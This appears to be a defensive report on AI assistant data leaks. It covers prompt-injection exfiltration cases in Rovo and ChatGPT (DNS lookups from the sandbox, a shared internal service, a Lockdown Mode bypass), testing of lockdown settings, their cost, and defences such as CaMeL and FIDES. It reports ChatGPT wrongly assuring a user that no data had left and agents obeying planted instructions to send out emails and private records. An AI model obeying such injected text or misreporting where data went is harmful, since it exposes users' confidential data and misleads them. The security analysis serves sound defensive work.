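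Administrators can instead block Rovo in particular apps or, with newer controls on the Enterprise plan, for particular groups of users. But if a site runs several Jira apps, Rovo's search and chat stay available as long as any of them has Rovo enabled. Removing the tool that opens web addresses might not be enough, because Rovo also displays images from web addresses. PromptArmor identified this as a second way for data to leave but did not demonstrate it in full.

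### Name lookups from ChatGPT's code sandbox

ChatGPT runs code in a sandbox when it analyses data. OpenAI said this sandbox could not make direct outbound requests, and ordinary attempts to reach the internet from it failed. But Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) showed that the sandbox could still look up domain names.

Before a computer can contact a website, it has to find the numerical address for the site's name. It sends the name to a lookup service, which may forward it to a server controlled by the name's owner. The owner can see which names people look up, and a name can contain data. The sandbox could therefore pass information to an attacker without connecting to the attacker's server. OpenAI's description was still literally true because the lookups were not direct requests.

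Check Point demonstrated this with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions for others to use, which acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results, described some symptoms and received an ordinary-looking assessment, while the attacker's server received the patient's name and the assessment. An attacker may prefer an assessment like this to the whole file because it is shorter and the model has already picked out what matters.

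ChatGPT showed no warning or request for approval. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, it confidently said no. According to Check Point, the model treated the sandbox as unable to send data out, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer. An assistant's account of where data went is therefore not evidence that a connection is closed.

Answers to the lookups could also carry an attacker's commands into the sandbox, bypassing the checks that normally apply to ChatGPT's actions. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before the report appeared.

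### A service that separate accounts shared

On 8 September, Check Point Research disclosed another gap, this one in the separation between customers. OpenAI gives each account its own sandbox and prevents the sandboxes from contacting each other. But code sometimes needs extra software, so every sandbox could reach an internal service that supplied it, which meant OpenAI didn't have to give the sandboxes internet access.

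The service let a sandbox attach notes to the items it stored. As TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains, another account's sandbox could read those notes moments later. This let two accounts exchange data even though neither could contact the other directly.

eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) describes the demonstration, in which a planted instruction made the victim's ChatGPT look for a task in the shared service. ChatGPT carried out the task by reading email from the victim's connected Gmail account, then left the result for the attacker's ChatGPT account to collect. It also answered the victim's question. The attacker needed neither a password nor an outside server, so a list of blocked websites would not have helped.

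The channel no longer worked when Check Point completed its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had withdrawn the internal service involved.

"Isolated" can mean several things, and a vendor may mean only one of them. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes an older case in which each user had a separate sandbox, but all of one user's custom GPTs shared it and could read each other's files. OpenAI fixed that in May 2024. A buyer should ask whether the sandbox is isolated from the internet, from other customers and from the same user's other assistants.

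### Relevance to uploaded files and Lockdown Mode

Of these cases, only Rovo's involved hidden text in an uploaded file. Check Point demonstrated the name-lookup flaw with a pasted prompt and with a custom GPT. For the shared service, it described the same two routes and a third, a shared conversation. In the doctor demonstration, the patient's PDF supplied the data, but the instructions came from the custom GPT.

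A pasted prompt reaches the model as the user's own request, and a custom GPT's instructions come from the person who configured it. A model has more reason to follow either than a stray command in a supplier's PDF. An instruction in a file could also have used either way out if ChatGPT had followed it, but the demonstrations do not show how often it would have done so.

These reports also do not show that Lockdown Mode failed. Check Point's March report did not mention the setting, although OpenAI had introduced it a week before completing the repair. eSecurity Planet and TechRadar did not mention it either when they described the shared service. Lockdown Mode might have blocked one route, both, or neither.

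Check Point got past Lockdown Mode using a flaw in ChatGPT's web-page previews, which it disclosed on 5 November. According to Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, a post on a small security vendor's blog, ChatGPT gained these previews in February, the month OpenAI introduced the setting. Previews ran in their own sandbox, and ChatGPT asked the user before letting one contact an outside site, but some pop-up windows escaped both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

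In one desktop version of ChatGPT, the pop-up did not need a click, so a malicious custom GPT could send out the whole chat while the user talked to it. The published attacks again started from a prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat. They are direct evidence of a gap in Lockdown Mode, but not of a successful attack through a file.

After OpenAI's repair on 18 September, Check Point retried the technique and it no longer worked. Duggan notes that Check Point reported no real attacks and did not establish how long the gap had existed. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* adds that OpenAI made the repair on its own servers. Customers had nothing to install, but the public disclosure came seven weeks later, so an organisation relying on Lockdown Mode could have been unaware of the gap the whole time.

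### List every tool that is still active

An organisation should test a lockdown setting before relying on it. The tester needs an account with the same plan, role and connectors as the staff who will use the assistant, because an administrator's account may give a different result.

The check starts with a list of every tool that stays active when the setting is on. Feature names are too coarse for this because one feature can involve several tools. Rovo's web search involved two, and the one that stayed on was enough to leak data. The list should have separate entries for searching the web, opening an address, displaying an image, previewing a page, running code, and reading or changing something through a connector. It should also cover each version of the product that staff use, since the preview flaw was worse in a desktop app than in a browser.

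The obvious places to start listing the assistant's outside connections are the administrator's console, the product documentation and the release notes. A written request to the vendor can then cover anything missing. The assistant's answers can add connections to the list, but they are not a good reason to leave one out.

For each tool, the tester should check whether a request can contain text the model wrote and whether an outsider could read that text. If both are true, data can leave the closed setting through that tool.

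### Ask which setting removes each tool

The next step is to match each tool with the setting that removes it. The setting has to be a deterministic control, so telling the model not to use a tool does not count.

The table gives the main questions and the most useful place to look for a test request.

| Tool | Question for the vendor | Where to look for a test request |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Does turning it off also remove the tool that opens results? | Log of a test website |
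| Opening an address | Does the setting cover addresses that the model composes? | Log of a test website |
| Images and previews | Does the setting cover every app, and any windows that a preview opens? | Log of a test website and the organisation's network log |
| Running code | Does the setting block name lookups? Which internal services can the code reach, and do other customers share them? | Mostly the vendor's own records |
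| Reading through a connector | Which role or setting removes access? | Audit logs of the assistant and the connected service |
| Sending or editing through a connector | Does the setting cover every recipient, including the user? | Audit logs of the assistant and the connected service |

The vendor should answer in writing and name the setting, the plan and the app. A forum post by another customer is not enough. If the vendor cannot identify a setting that removes a tool, the organisation should treat the tool as open.

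The check should also cover whether another setting can restore the tool. For example, an administrator who blocks Rovo in one Jira app may find it still available through another app on the same site.

### Confirm the answers with network and audit logs

A tester can check many of these answers without using private data or trying to trick the model. The organisation puts a harmless page at an unpublished address on a website it controls, and the tester asks the assistant to open the page.

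The tester should do this first with the lockdown setting off. If the request appears in the website's log, the test works, and the tester can turn the setting on and try again with a different unpublished page. Without the first run, an empty log might only mean that the tester made a mistake. If a request arrives with the setting on, that connection is open, whatever the assistant shows in its answer.

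An empty log on the second run is some evidence that the setting works, but not proof. The model may have declined the request or chosen a different tool, and it might act differently next time. The tester should repeat the request several times and check the audit log to see whether software blocked the tool or the model never tried it. If only the model's refusal prevented the connection, the setting has not closed it.

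In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so it could answer correctly about a well-known website without making a live request. Using an unpublished page for the check also rules out this explanation for a correct answer.

The organisation's own network log is mainly useful for detecting images and pop-ups that load on an employee's computer. The test website's log can also record requests that the vendor's computers send to that site.

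OpenAI includes audit logs among its controls for enterprise customers, but an administrator still has to find out what they contain. A useful entry records the user, the tool, the time and the full destination. If it records only that the assistant opened a page, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the address contained private data. The chat history can't replace these logs. When a user reopened the Rovo chat after PromptArmor's attack, the chat showed the suggested ticket changes but no sign of the leak.

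This check would probably have exposed Rovo's remaining web tool but missed the two ChatGPT sandbox flaws, which specialists found by examining parts of the system that customers normally don't see. For flaws of that kind, the organisation can ask the vendor whether and when outside specialists tested the sandbox, and whether the lockdown setting was on, since tests of the ordinary product don't show whether that setting works.

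The organisation can also reduce what an undiscovered flaw would expose. In the shared-service demonstration, ChatGPT could read the victim's email only because the victim had connected Gmail. eSecurity Planet recommends removing unnecessary connections and using OpenAI's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. That setting might have interrupted the attempt to read the email, but it would not necessarily have stopped the transfer to the attacker, because the data did not leave through Gmail.

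### Repeat the check after product updates

ChatGPT's web-page previews, which later let data out, arrived in the same month as Lockdown Mode. A list of tools made a few weeks earlier would not have included them.

The organisation should repeat the check when the vendor adds a tool, changes a connector or releases a new app, and when its own administrators change a role or switch plans. Vendors also change products without telling customers, so the organisation should repeat the check on a regular schedule too. Every three months would be reasonable for an assistant that handles sensitive files. Each repeat has to begin with a new list of tools, because the old tests would miss any tool added since they were written.

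A vendor's announcement of a repair is another reason to test, because the repair may fix only one of several flaws in a feature. About a week before Check Point disclosed its Lockdown Mode bypass, Parameter Labs described a different flaw in the same preview feature, according to The Hacker News. That flaw could give an attacker control of a user's account after the user opened a shared chat and clicked on the preview. Check Point confirmed that the two flaws were separate.

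The tester should record the date, app, account role, settings and result of each test, so that a colleague can repeat it and see what changed. If a connection is open, the organisation can remove connectors or withdraw the assistant from the people with the most sensitive data until the vendor fixes the problem. PromptArmor waited more than ten weeks for Atlassian before publishing, so staff need to be able to work under these restrictions for months.

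## What is lost when outside connections are cut

In Lockdown Mode, a buyer who only wants a supplier's PDF summarised loses almost nothing. If the buyer also wants the prices in the PDF checked, the assistant may rely on a stored copy of the supplier's website that shows last month's prices.

How much people lose with this setting therefore depends on what they use the assistant for. Someone who mostly edits documents may hardly notice it, while someone who spends the day checking prices and updating records may lose most of the benefit.

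### Which office tasks suffer

The table sorts common tasks by what the assistant needs for them.

| What the task needs | Examples | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the user supplies | Summarising a contract, comparing two bids, translating a letter, analysing an uploaded spreadsheet | Works as before |
| Public information that changes slowly | Explaining an established regulation, finding out what a company makes | Usually works, but some stored pages may be missing |
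| Current public information | Checking an exchange rate, a supplier's price or a new security warning | Unreliable; the user has to look up the fact and paste it in |
| Many public sources | Writing a market survey | Deep research is off; the user can still ask questions one at a time from stored pages |
| Current internal information | Finding the latest version of a contract, checking a calendar | Depends on the account and the connectors allowed |
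| An action in another system | Sending an email, updating a hiring tracker, filling in a web form | ChatGPT can write the text; the user usually has to do the rest |

Many jobs combine several of these. To answer a supplier, the buyer might have the assistant read the offer, check a price, draft a reply and send it. In Lockdown Mode, the assistant can still read the offer and draft the reply, which would take a person the longest. The buyer has to check the price and send the reply, which takes a few minutes.

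Deep research has no such quick substitute. A report that draws on dozens of sources could take an employee half a day, even with ChatGPT answering questions from stored pages. A few such reports can take more time than all the small lookups combined.

An organisation can estimate what share of its requests need outside connections by taking a random sample of recent requests and marking those that needed live information or an action in another system. If 30 of 200 sampled requests did, the true share is probably between about 10% and 20%, which is precise enough for a first decision.

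### What models lose without web search

OpenAI has published no figures on how much work people lose in Lockdown Mode, and no one else seems to have measured it. The closest evidence comes from tests of the same model with and without web search.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that commercial chatbots were much less accurate on fresh news without web search. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they had a language model write multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories, then put the questions to the chatbots. On US and Canadian news, the chatbots scored 89% to 97% with web search and 51% to 61% without it. The drop was smallest for GPT-5, at 31 percentage points, and largest for Grok 4, at 46 points. Out of 25 questions a day, Grok 4's errors rose from fewer than one to about 12.

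The scores without search overstate what the chatbots knew, because each question had five options and a random guess would be right one time in five. The average score without search was about 57%. If the chatbots guessed at random whenever they did not know, they knew only about 46% of the answers. In ordinary use, nobody supplies a list of options, so the gap between performance with and without search could be wider.

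Lockdown Mode falls between the two conditions, since ChatGPT can still read stored pages. There may be no stored copy of a story published this morning, so the loss on questions about it could approach the full 31 to 46 points. A better model will not fix this, because its training data cannot include this morning's news. For an event from last year, stored pages should work nearly as well as live ones.

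On reference material, the loss from cutting web search depends more on the choice of model. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea. With web search, GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model, rose from 32.2% to 81.9%, close to large commercial models without search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points from search on one section of the test, and its running cost rose 538-fold.

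*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test of whether models could spot and correct false statements. Search helped throughout, but strong models gained little, and weak models with search could still do worse than the best models without it. An organisation that cuts web access can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by using a stronger model, at least for facts already public when the model was trained.

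Search does not improve every aspect of an answer. *WildSEEK* (2026) evaluated how models answer people's requests for information. Turning search on did not reduce the models' tendency to frame answers around the United States. The overall failure rate rose slightly, and only Gemini 3.1 improved significantly.

### Long agent tasks and research

Agents may lose very little on technical work when they already have the necessary files and tools. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours for each. The models could search and read a stored copy of the web dated 1 October 2026 in half of the 2,080 attempts, and had no web access in the other half. On a scale where 1 was the estimated best achievable result, web access changed the average score by 0.003, well within the margin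 of error.

One possible explanation is that the models used the web in only 13% of the attempts that allowed it. Cole and colleagues therefore told two of the models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to research earlier work before writing any code. The models searched in 79 of 80 attempts but scored the same as in matching attempts without web access.

A review of what the models found online suggests why. Of 180 retrieved ideas that reached the finished work, 132 also appeared in the same model's attempts without the web. The models could usually produce a suitable method without searching, but had more trouble adapting it to the problem. Search mostly supplied small facts, such as the exact form of a command. In the cases reviewed, search did not harm the finished work, although three attempts lost two hours or more on ideas from the web that the model later abandoned.

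This test most closely resembles Lockdown Mode's use of stored pages, because the search tool could not fall back on the live web. But the tasks came with documentation and data, and the models could not download software in either condition. The result is encouraging for a team that uses an agent to improve its own code, though it is weak evidence about an office task that needs today's price or a colleague's latest email.

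The loss of deep research is harder to assess. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that an agent may do well on a browsing test by proposing an answer from memory and using search mainly to confirm it. A test built on facts the model already knows would therefore understate what people lose when deep research is off. Many of the losses from turning off agent mode are clear without a benchmark. For example, ChatGPT can no longer submit forms on websites it cannot reach.

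None of these studies compares live pages with stored ones, the comparison most relevant to Lockdown Mode. An organisation could test this by running about 100 recent requests twice, once with the setting on and once with it off. Someone who does not know which setting produced each answer can then mark the answers and estimate how long each job would take to finish. The requests should contain nothing confidential, and the test account should have no private connectors or memories, because outside connections will be open in half of the runs.

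### Stored pages and new threats

An out-of-date page can be particularly harmful when the question is about security. If an employee asks whether a program is safe to install, ChatGPT may say yes because it relied on a page stored before anyone discovered a flaw in the program, and nothing in the answer will look wrong.

Even a short delay can matter, because AI has helped cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Software flaws were the way in for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's annual report. OpenAI gives no maximum age for the stored pages that ChatGPT reads in Lockdown Mode. A page stored in October would not mention the bypass of the mode that Check Point disclosed on 5 November.

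Security staff should read new warnings in an ordinary browser, directly from the software's maker or a government agency. They can still paste a warning into ChatGPT and ask what it means for their systems.

Cutting live access also removes one way to catch false claims in uploaded files. If a supplier's document contains hidden text claiming a security certification, an assistant with live access might check the certifier's register and find that the company isn't listed. In Lockdown Mode, it may have no current copy of the register.

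But that check was never very reliable. Suzgun and colleagues put one false detail in each of a set of news questions, for example by attributing a statistic to the wrong organisation. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions fell to between 19% and 70%, even with search on. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Buyers who care about the certification should look it up themselves, whichever setting the assistant uses.

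### When staff turn the setting off

On personal and self-serve Business accounts, the easiest workaround is to turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat. This does little harm if the chat contains only a question about public information and ChatGPT's memory is off. Turning it off halfway through a job is dangerous. If the buyer has already uploaded the supplier's PDF and a confidential contract, and then turns Lockdown Mode off to check one price, a hidden instruction in the PDF could cause ChatGPT to leak the contract.

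The buyer can avoid most of that risk by checking the price in a new chat, without either file, and copying the answer back. Staff need to learn this habit beforehand, because the option to turn the setting off is in the current chat and the reason to open a new chat instead is not obvious.

When OpenAI extended Lockdown Mode to personal accounts in June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that enabling either Lockdown Mode or Developer Mode disabled the other. A software developer who turned on Developer Mode for a short test could therefore also lose Lockdown Mode's protection. OpenAI's current help page does not mention this conflict, so a company with developers should check whether it still exists.

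There are no published figures on how often people turn Lockdown Mode off. An organisation whose staff can turn it off should ask them after a few weeks whether they do, and for which tasks. If most of them turn it off for the same task, that task needs a safer approved method.

### When staff move to unapproved tools

An employee may also take the work to a personal account or another company's assistant, which can be worse than leaving the approved assistant unrestricted. A confidential contract leaves the company's control as soon as the employee uploads it to a personal account, even if there is no attacker. If the employee also uploads the supplier's PDF, the assistant may read the hidden instruction with all its outside connections enabled.

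Use of unapproved AI is clearly common. Verizon announced in May 2026 that employee use of unapproved AI had tripled to 45%, but that figure also includes approved use. The underlying report, as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), gives 45% as the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not". The report's more useful figure is that 67% of users reached AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts. The report covers 2025, and Verizon sells security services.

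Other figures come from vendor surveys. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) describes three:

- Resume Now, a careers website, surveyed 1,020 employees, of whom 76% had used AI tools they found themselves for work.
- Research for Okta, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, put the share of workers using unapproved AI tools at 52%.
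- A survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for managing technical incidents, found that 43% of office professionals had entered work correspondence into public AI tools.

Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. The figure apparently comes from research by the office-technology company Ricoh. All four companies have a commercial interest in the subject. The surveys also ask different questions, so their similar percentages do not confirm one another.

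*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites the largest survey, a 2025 study of 48,000 people around the world. In that study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. People who hide their use of AI at work may also hide it from a survey, so the true figures could be higher.

None of this shows that restricting an approved assistant drives people away from it. Showing that would require following the same staff before and after the change, or comparing them with similar staff whose assistants kept their connections. Harish Peri, an executive at Okta, which sells an alternative to bans, says outright bans tend to push AI use out of sight. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves the risk almost unchanged, but that result depends on the model's assumptions.

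Lockdown Mode is also much milder than a ban. In the Resume Now survey, 52% of workers said their employer gave them no AI tools or only free public ones. Those workers have a stronger reason to look elsewhere than someone whose approved assistant still reads files and drafts text. I expect some people who depend on deep research or live data to turn to other tools, but few who mostly work on documents to do so.

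A company can reduce the temptation by telling staff where to take requests that Lockdown Mode cannot handle. Requests for public information might go to a separate approved account with no connectors, no memory and a rule against uploading files.

### False confidence

A setting called Lockdown Mode may also make people less careful. They might upload documents they would previously have kept out of ChatGPT, or stop checking its summaries against the originals, which would be a mistake because hidden text can still change an answer. No study seems to have measured either effect.

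Managers can make a similar mistake if they stop reviewing connectors and Codex's settings once Lockdown Mode is on. A company that introduces the mode should tell staff that files and answers need as much checking as before.

### A break-even example

The figures in this example are invented. A team makes 200 requests a week, and 15% of them, or 30, need live access. In Lockdown Mode, each of those takes an extra 20 minutes of someone's time, or 10 hours a week in total. At $60 an hour, the setting costs $600 a week, or $31,200 a year.

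Suppose a leak would cost the company $2 million. The setting pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of a leak by more than the annual cost divided by the cost of a leak:

$31,200 ÷ $2,000,000 = 0.0156, or 1.56 percentage points.

Cutting the chance from 3% a year to 1% would be enough, but cutting it from 3% to 2% would not.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone. The low and high values are also invented.

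| Assumption | Starting value | Low and high values | Break-even reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests needing live access | 15% | 5% and 30% | 0.52 and 3.12 |
| Extra time per request | 20 minutes | 5 and 60 minutes | 0.39 and 4.68 |
| Cost of an hour's work | $60 | $40 and $100 | 1.04 and 2.60 |
| Cost of a leak | $2 million | $200,000 and $5 million | 15.60 and 0.62 |

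Doubling any of the first three doubles the break-even point, while doubling the cost of a leak halves it. The cost of a leak has the largest effect in the table because it is the hardest to estimate. A study of 602 breached organisations, sponsored by IBM, puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). A single conversation with an assistant might expose much less than a typical breach, or it might expose an organisation's most important contract.

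The 20-minute average can also understate the cost. If two of the 30 weekly requests are deep research reports that each take an extra four hours, the yearly cost rises to $54,080 and the break-even point rises to 2.7 percentage points. A team that relies on such reports should count them separately.

The table omits the assumption that matters most, which is the chance of a leak without the setting. To be worthwhile, Lockdown Mode would have to reduce that chance by 1.56 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance is only 1% a year. At 2%, the setting would have to prevent 78% of leaks, and at 10%, about 16%.

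The chance of a leak depends heavily on how often the assistant reads a hostile file. At GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, reading ten hostile files a year, once each, gives about a 2% chance of a leak if every hidden instruction the model obeys causes one. The setting is then worth the lost working time if it prevents at least three-quarters of leaks. With five files, the chance is about 1%, and the setting isn't worth the lost time even if it prevents every leak. If hundreds of employees ask about the same hostile file, the lost time could be trivial compared with the risk of a leak.

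Without a reliable count of hostile files, the calculation cannot settle the question for a typical office, but it can still rule out some choices. A company that reads only its own staff's documents has little reason to pay $31,200 a year, while a company that invites files from strangers and gives the assistant access to valuable contracts has a strong reason to do so. A small firm that would go bankrupt after a $2 million loss may also reasonably pay more than the break-even figure.

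Workarounds also change the result. If the restrictions lead some staff to use unapproved tools, and this adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a leak, Lockdown Mode has to cut the risk inside ChatGPT by 2.56 points instead of 1.56. Those employees would no longer be waiting for live information, so the company would recover some of the lost time, but it would take on a risk it cannot see.

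The cost is much lower if the company restricts only the work that needs protection. Suppose 40 of the 200 weekly requests involve confidential contracts, and the same 15% of those need live access. Restricting only those 40 would cost $6,240 a year, and the setting would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a leak by 0.31 percentage points.

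## Choosing which connections to leave open

A company that restricts only its sensitive work has to decide whose assistant to restrict and which connections that work still needs. Five common arrangements fall between full access and full lockdown, and a company can combine them.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown for some roles | Data that people in those roles use | Those people lose live information and outside actions | A colleague outside the role can open the same data |
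| Read-only connectors | Records in other services, which the assistant can no longer change | Staff make changes and send messages themselves | The assistant can still collect private data, which may leave by another route |
| Allowlist | Data that would have gone to an unlisted destination | Staff lose all other sites, and somebody has to maintain the list | An attacker can also use a listed destination |
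| Approval before each outward action | Data in any request that the user recognises as wrong | Time and attention | Users approve too readily, or the data leaves before they answer |
| Separate sessions | Private data, by keeping it away from untrusted files | Staff move material between sessions by hand | Memory or pasted text brings the two together |

If ten people can open the contracts folder and only three have the Lockdown Mode role, an attacker can still reach the contracts through the other seven. An administrator should therefore list everyone who can open the data before assigning the role.

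*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that allowlists and approvals both judge one step at a time, but a leak can consist of steps that are each acceptable. An assistant may have permission to read a contract and to open a listed website, and neither rule prevents it from sending the contract's details to that website. A sandbox that permits email has the same problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an injected instruction can make the assistant send data out in a plausible-looking message.

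### OpenAI's ranking of connectors and actions

OpenAI sorts connectors and their actions into two tiers for administrators who manage people in Lockdown Mode. It has no low-risk tier.

- **High risk, not recommended:** any action, including reading, in a connector the organisation does not trust; and write actions in a trusted connector if outsiders might see the result.
- **Medium risk, use with caution:** write actions in a trusted connector if only trusted people can see the result; read actions in a trusted connector; and sources that an administrator manages and OpenAI indexes in advance.

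Within the medium tier, OpenAI considers write actions riskier than read actions.

An attacker would find it hard to get data out through a read action in a trusted connector, because the action changes nothing the attacker could look at. But a read action can supply the data to steal. When the buyer's assistant searches the company's contracts, it brings their contents into the same conversation as the supplier's hidden instruction, and they can then leak through any outside connection that is still open. Making the contracts connector read-only prevents changes to the contracts but does little to keep them secret.

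Reading from an untrusted connector is worse because whoever runs the service receives the assistant's search requests, which can carry private data just as a web search can.

A write action creates or changes something, such as a message, a comment or a record. If an outsider can see the result, the attacker only has to get the assistant to write private data there. The administrator therefore needs to know who can see it. Even the company's own document store may contain folders shared with suppliers, and somebody may share other folders later. A record that only staff can open may still leak data if it loads an image from outside, as Notion's hiring tracker did.

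### Separate sessions for untrusted files and private data

Willison argues that people who combine tools themselves must avoid giving an assistant private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out at the same time. They can do this by using separate sessions, without permanently turning anything off. The buyer could summarise the supplier's PDF in a session with no connectors or memory, then open another session to work with the company's contracts.

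The weak point is the text the buyer copies from one session to the other. A summary of the PDF may repeat the hidden instruction, and pasting that summary into a session with contracts and web access brings all three conditions together again. Copying only the prices and dates is much safer. If the buyer needs to paste longer passages, the session with the contracts should be in Lockdown Mode.

People sometimes forget to switch sessions, so software that separates the work automatically would be more reliable. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that opens an isolated branch of an agent's work when needed, instead of permanently dividing the work among several agents.

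### How CaMeL limits what a file can change

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and co-authors published in 2025, lets an assistant keep its tools but prevents an untrusted file from choosing how to use them. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison for pairing two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the steps. Suppose the buyer asks for a summary of the supplier's PDF and wants the assistant to email it to a manager:

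1. A planning model reads the buyer's request and a description of the available tools, but not the PDF. It writes a short program that opens the file, has it summarised and sends the summary to the manager.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps the PDF's text in a variable, which the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and writes the summary.
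4. The software records that the summary came from the PDF, along with who may read it.
5. Before the email goes out, the software checks it against a security policy. Such a policy is a small function that inspects the proposed action and its contents, then allows or denies it and gives a reason, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.

The assistant will not follow an instruction in the PDF to search the company's contracts, because the program has no such step, but the instruction can still distort the summary. The policy check matters when the program does handle private data. For example, it can block an email that contains contract details if the recipient has no right to read them.

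The fixed program is also CaMeL's main limitation. If the buyer asks the assistant to carry out whatever tasks a supplier's email lists, the planning model cannot write the steps without reading the email. It can write alternative sets of steps in advance, but then a hostile file may influence which set the software follows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found that a fake button could make the agent follow steps the planner had prepared for a real one.

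CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents handled the instruction safely as data, but the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately.

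The software that tracks data can contain mistakes too. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL could treat a value as public even though it revealed a secret. When a secret condition determined whether a step ran, the tracker marked a variable as secret if the step changed it, but not if the program skipped the step, even though skipping it could also reveal whether the condition was met.

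### Labelling data by source

Information-flow control labels data and blocks movements that the labels forbid. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which record how sensitive the data is, from integrity labels, which record how much to trust it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the assistant combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. Anything derived from an untrusted PDF is untrusted, even if the rest of the material came from staff. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

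Before each action, the software compares the labels with a policy. FIDES has two main rules:

- **Trusted action.** The assistant may act only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to act.
- **Permitted flow.** The assistant may send data only to people who are entitled to read it.

Satisfying either rule can be enough for actions that send data out. A buyer can therefore ask the assistant to send a contract to an outside lawyer, but an instruction in the supplier's PDF cannot make the assistant send it.

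If the main model read the PDF directly, its whole conversation would become untrusted, and the software would block many later actions. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text in variables and giving it to a second model without tools, much as CaMeL does. The main difference is that FIDES plans one step at a time, so the main model can choose to read the hidden text, with tighter restrictions on what it does afterwards. The main model can also limit the second model to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A hostile email could make that answer wrong, but it could hardly pass an instruction to the main model through a yes or no.

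### How many tasks the assistant can still complete

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. The attack tests add planted instructions. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | Tasks | Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Office | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 59.0% |
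| FIDES | Slack | GPT-4o | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| FIDES | Banking | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| FIDES | Travel | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| CaMeL without data policies | All 97, divided among several agents | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| CaMeL without data policies | All 97, divided among several agents | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Data policies added to CaMeL | Banking | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |

The FIDES figures come from Costa and colleagues, the next two rows from Peters-Gill and colleagues, and the last from Garby and colleagues.

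In the attack tests, the assistant followed 152 planted instructions without FIDES and none with FIDES and its policies. CaMeL's separation cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark is now too easy to show what the defence adds to a strong model. Attackers who adapt their wording would be a better test.

Stronger models lose less performance under these designs because they write better plans, but the loss also depends on the kind of work. Many banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and act on it, which these designs restrict. When Garby and colleagues turned on CaMeL's data policies, it completed 18 of 48 attempts at banking tasks, down from 32.

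Other tests of CaMeL gave worse results. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. Peters-Gill and colleagues may have got better results partly because they told the planning model in advance what format each tool's output would have. The model needs this information because it is never shown the output.

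A system can avoid leaking data simply by failing to do its work. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection in its tests came from runs that did no useful work. In 4,706 of these 5,581 runs, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping. The tests used only one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which often failed to write the kind of program CaMeL needs. A vendor that reports no successful attacks should therefore also report how many ordinary tasks its product completed.

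### Using labels to ask for fewer approvals

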